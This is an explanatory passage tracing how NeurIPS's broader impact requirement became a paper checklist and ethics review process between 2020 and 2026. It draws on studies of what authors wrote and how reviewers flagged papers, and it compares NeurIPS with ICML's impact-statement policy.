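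Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, raised a calmer version of the same worry in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). He saw legitimate reasons to reject a paper, such as a breach of professional ethics or results based on biased data. But he thought there was "a fine line" between rejecting papers for those reasons and rejecting them because reviewers dislike the outcome or the questions. The chairs' summary, which he quoted, gave no reasons for the four rejections, so he could not tell which kind they were.

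## How the requirement was revised from 2021 to 2026

The broader impact section was compulsory at NeurIPS for only one year. In March 2021, the program chairs of the next conference replaced it with a paper checklist. Every author had to answer its questions about research practice, one of which was about harm to society.

In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, the chairs (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) wrote that authors wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly and more flexibility in how they discussed it. The chairs had read a survey of the 2020 authors, followed the workshop on broader impacts and talked to researchers inside and outside the field. NeurIPS had also used a checklist since 2019 on reproducibility, meaning whether others can repeat an experiment and get the same result. The chairs combined the two efforts and put the questions in the paper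 template, hoping that authors would notice them early. Prunkl and colleagues had warned that a separate section written at the end could turn ethics into a formality. The template made it easier to start early, but authors could still leave the checklist until just before the deadline.

Authors answered yes, no or "n/a" and could add a short justification. The chairs generally preferred a yes, but said a no was sometimes fine and would not be grounds for rejection. Authors could now discuss harms wherever they fitted best in the paper, and no longer had to discuss benefits. Hecht and colleagues had complained in 2018 that most papers advertised their benefits anyway.

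### Space, candour and guidance

The 2020 statement had not counted towards the page limit, but from 2021 discussion of impacts did. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to give priority to societal impacts when using the extra space. Most 2020 statements would have fit easily on the added page. But the chairs did not reserve it for impacts, and an author could use all of it for another experiment, which technical reviewers would probably miss sooner than a discussion of impacts.

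The chairs also promised to tell reviewers that authors should be "rewarded, rather than punished" for being open about limitations and possible harms, but did not say what the reward would be. The promise addressed Hullman's worry about authors who volunteered a risk.

Authors and reviewers also got public ethics guidelines for the first time. According to *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021), a committee of machine learning researchers, AI ethicists and legal scholars drafted them, starting from the instructions that NeurIPS had given its ethics reviewers the year before. One part covered possible harms to society, and the other covered research practice, such as the handling of personal data. The committee was responding to requests for more structure and transparency, and cited three of them, including the GovAI guide's companion article by Prunkl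 and colleagues. That article therefore had some influence on the conference's rules, though the guide itself did not.

### What authors wrote once the section was optional

Far fewer authors discussed impact in 2021, when they no longer had to. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, used a program to search that year's accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found discussions in 768 of them, or 33%. In 2020, about 90% of accepted papers had included a statement that did more than opt out.

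A search for set phrases can miss discussions that use other words. To check for this, the team read a dozen of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no discussion of societal impact. A sample this small could easily contain no such discussion even if one in ten of the unmatched papers had one. But if one in five did, fewer than half of all accepted papers would still have discussed impact.

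The discussions in the main text had a median length of 113 words, slightly shorter than the 2020 statements. Of the papers with a discussion, 29% had one in an appendix, where it didn't take space from the results. NeurIPS had made the discussion optional and started counting it toward the page limit in the same year, so nobody can tell from these figures how much each change contributed to the drop.

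Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 discussions to find out whether authors thought they could do anything about the harms they described, and whom they held responsible. In 14% of the sample, authors wrote about malicious users, who might make deepfakes or spy on people. In 18%, they warned about uses outside the settings for which they had designed the method. Both warnings are reasonable, but they concern harms that result from someone else's decision.

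Only 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, and about 2% had put one into practice. One team in this last group worked on transformers, a type of model that takes a lot of computing power to train. The team was worried about the environmental impact, so it provided an approximate method that needed much less computation.

Other authors left the problem to future research or to practitioners, whom they told to take care without explaining how. Others argued that the harms belonged to their whole subfield. A team working on clustering (sorting data into groups of similar items) wrote that clustering in general can raise fairness and privacy problems but that their paper was not expected to add new ones. They may well have been right, since a small improvement to a common method adds little to a known danger. But if every team reasons this way, nobody deals with the danger. Liu and colleagues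 recommended that authors separate the harms specific to their paper from those common to the area, and begin with the specific ones.

They also worried that researchers who write about harms beyond their control might become more convinced that they are not responsible. This is plausible, but the team studied texts and did not measure whether writing them changed researchers' beliefs.

### The ethics reviews of 2021

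The ethics reviews expanded as the statements became rarer. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reported that the conference recruited 105 ethics reviewers and that ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions, about 3%. Unlike in 2020, the organisers sent the ethics reviewers every flagged paper, even those unlikely to be accepted, because they wanted the process to be "educational, not prohibitive".

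The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors dealt with the ethical concerns, and all eight were eventually published. They rejected one because they thought its authors could not make the necessary changes in time. The organisers of a separate track for datasets and benchmarks rejected another partly for ethical reasons. Ethics reviewers assessed many more papers than in 2020, but despite Domingos's fears, the conference rejected even fewer on ethical grounds.

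The organisers were less successful at identifying which papers needed an ethics review. In a wider experiment on peer review, two independent committees each reviewed the same 882 submissions. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 papers and those on the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both, so whether a paper got an ethics review depended heavily on who reviewed it.

Some reviewers flagged papers because they disliked how the authors presented their results. Others flagged suspected plagiarism, which the organisers had mistakenly listed as an ethical issue. Reviewers also overlooked papers on generating faces or voices, and papers that used datasets that had been withdrawn by their creators for ethical reasons. The organisers found some of these late in the process by searching for keywords.

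The ethics reviewers often disagreed with each other too. Based on the percentages that Bengio and colleagues published, in about a quarter of cases where two ethics reviewers assessed a paper, one found an ethical issue and the other did not. In more than a third, they agreed that there was none.

Dropping the separate section gave authors more flexibility, but it also made ethics reviewers' work harder. Reviewers were not supposed to have to read whole papers, but they found it difficult to judge whether authors had considered an issue from only the passages the checklist pointed to. The organisers acknowledged that dedicated sections on impacts and limitations would make this easier.

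Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. About a fifth raised matters of policy, such as missing approval for research on people or animals. About 70% raised issues that needed more judgement, including discrimination, surveillance and questionable datasets. Half recommended that authors identify or discuss a problem more fully, and 27% recommended steps to reduce the harm. Two thirds suggested adding something to the paper, while only 6% suggested removing something. One ethics reviewer wanted a team to drop its experiments on predicting whether people are attractive. Another recommended removing a withdrawn dataset of 80 million small images. The authors agreed to replace it, and explained that they had used it only because an earlier published paper had.

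In all 56 cases where authors replied to a public ethics review, they were open to at least some of the suggestions, but these authors were probably more cooperative than most. The reviews of 215 rejected papers stayed private, and authors replied to only 31% of all ethics reviews, compared with 58% of the public ones. The organisers checked promised changes before acceptance only for conditionally accepted papers.

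### Different problems, different remedies

In 2021, reviewers could use the same form to flag missing consent, poor evaluation or a danger from future misuse. *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* (Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) argued that people were confusing separate kinds of problem and that each needed its own remedies. The paper drew heavily on discussions at the 2020 workshop.

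They distinguished research integrity, harms caused by the research process, and downstream consequences. Integrity is about whether others can rely on the findings. The scientific community can mostly look after this itself by peer-reviewing papers, releasing code and trying to repeat results.

People who can be harmed during research include study subjects, workers who label data, and pedestrians near a driverless car being tested. Review boards can protect subjects, and labour laws can protect workers. Conferences can add their own rules, such as a minimum wage for data workers.

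Downstream consequences are harder to manage because they depend on what other people do later. Impact statements may make researchers think about these consequences, and funders can consider them when choosing projects. But Ashurst and colleagues also wanted laws to govern deployed systems, and warned against placing a disproportionate burden on researchers to make up for missing regulation.

Fixing one problem can worsen another. Better privacy protection for research subjects might make possible a study whose results others later use to invade the public's privacy. A review board would see only the improvement for the subjects.

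Ashurst and colleagues found that remedies for downstream consequences were the least developed, and that there was little agreement on how they should work. They suggested that researchers might have more responsibility if their work is close to practical use or could make very new applications possible, and less if it is theoretical or a small improvement. Under this test, a general method that opens up many new uses would need more discussion, whereas the 2020 NeurIPS exemption allowed researchers to leave that discussion out.

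Their argument also exposes a weakness of the checklist, which covers all three areas in the same format. Readers can check whether authors have released their code, but when authors say they have discussed negative impacts, readers can confirm only that the discussion exists, not whether it identifies the harms that matter.

In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, Hullman proposed that authors discuss impacts alongside related work and cite critical scholarship there. Researchers already know how to review earlier studies and that reviewers may object if they omit an important one. Critics of a technology also have less reason than its developers to play down its harms. Authors could begin with what experts had written and add their own thoughts only where they saw a gap.

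Priyanka Nanayakkara, who read a draft, pointed out that the requirement rests on the idea that authors are uniquely placed to comment on their own work. Hullman partly agreed, because authors understand the details better than most critics. But she thought it was contradictory to treat the consequences as hard to see while expecting people who had never considered them to describe them well.

A reader objected in the comments that authors would hurriedly copy citations to the same few critical papers from one another, even when those papers were bad or out of date. The objection is serious because a citation can make an empty statement look researched. Hullman replied that authors of low-risk work could presumably still skip the discussion. She thought researchers could test whether her approach made statements better and easier to write. Another comment recommended the GovAI guide, by then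 almost four years old, as "pretty structured guidance".

Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025), who cite the guide, studied the problem inside companies. Barocas had worked on the 2022 paper with Ashurst, and Wortman Vaughan was one of the chairs who introduced the checklist. They interviewed 25 industry researchers and tested a template for assessing societal impact with 15 interns. A trial of that size can show whether people find a template usable, but is too small to show whether using one makes research less harmful.

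### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS has kept the basic arrangement of 2021. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors that they don't need a section called "broader impacts" but should still consider potential negative impacts. They may discuss these anywhere in the paper, within the nine-page limit.

The checklist has become stricter. In 2021, authors could leave out the justifications for their answers, and could omit the checklist from the published version of an accepted paper. In the 2026 template, NeurIPS tells authors to justify every answer in a sentence or two, even "N/A". It publishes the completed checklist with the paper and rejects without review any submission that omits it. Answering "no" is still generally not grounds for rejection.

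Question 10 in the template is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. Authors who answer "No" or "N/A" should explain why the work has no impact or why they have not discussed it. But in its separate checklist guidelines, NeurIPS asks only about negative impacts, and only if the question is appropriate to the paper. An author who discusses harms but no benefits could therefore answer "No" under the template and "Yes" under the guidelines.

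NeurIPS now gives clearer advice on general methods than it did in 2020. It asks authors to mention a harm if there is a direct path to it from their work. A team that improves image generators might point out that people could use them for deepfakes, but a team with a generic way to train neural networks need not mention that it could speed up the training of such generators. NeurIPS also tells authors to consider what could happen when a technology works correctly, when it gives wrong results and when somebody misuses it. This advice is much more helpful than the 2020 template, though researchers who develop very general methods can still say little.

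Ethics reviewers can comment on risks and recommend ways to reduce them, but they cannot reject a paper. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS describes the main review as the only process for deciding acceptance. In extreme cases, however, the program chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality. When this happened in the past, NeurIPS gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

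NeurIPS still instructs reviewers to reward candour about harms, but the review form has no score for it, only a question about whether authors have adequately addressed the limitations and implications of their work. Revealing a serious risk may also still lead a reviewer to flag the paper. However, NeurIPS tells reviewers to request an ethics review only for concerns that would justify rejection if correct, which should protect authors who disclose ordinary risks.

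Leaving out harmful uses has also become riskier for authors. The handbook's examples of a clear ethics concern include a paper that doesn't discuss how people could use its method for harm as well as good. The conference may ask for a revision of such a paper or reject it, whereas in 2020 NeurIPS ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its impact section. The new rule gives authors a better reason to disclose a risk that reviewers are likely to spot, but does little to encourage them to disclose one that only they know about.

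The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another leading conference, went the other way. By early 2024, as Hullman reported, it required a separate impact statement, in almost the same words NeurIPS had used in 2020. In 2026 ICML still had a policy on impact statements in its call for papers. The main differences are these:

| Conference | Separate section? | Counts towards page limit? | Which impacts? |
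|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Required | No | Positive and negative |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Optional | Yes | Negative |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Optional | Yes | Both in the template, negative in the guidelines |
| ICML, early 2024 | Required | No | Ethical aspects and future societal consequences |

In 2024, ICML supplied a standard sentence that authors could use to meet the requirement. Authors who used it stated that their work aimed to advance machine learning and had many potential consequences, none of which "we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Hullman found this slightly amusing because it sounded like what authors would think without any requirement.

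But ICML also warned authors to consider whether they had more to say, because the statement would be visible if somebody later flagged the paper for ethics review. An author who had used the standard sentence for dangerous work would then look careless or evasive. This gives people who write risky papers some reason to be frank, while those who write harmless ones can still use the standard sentence, which takes only a minute. The warning has little effect, though, if reviewers flag papers as rarely and inconsistently as they did at NeurIPS in 2021.
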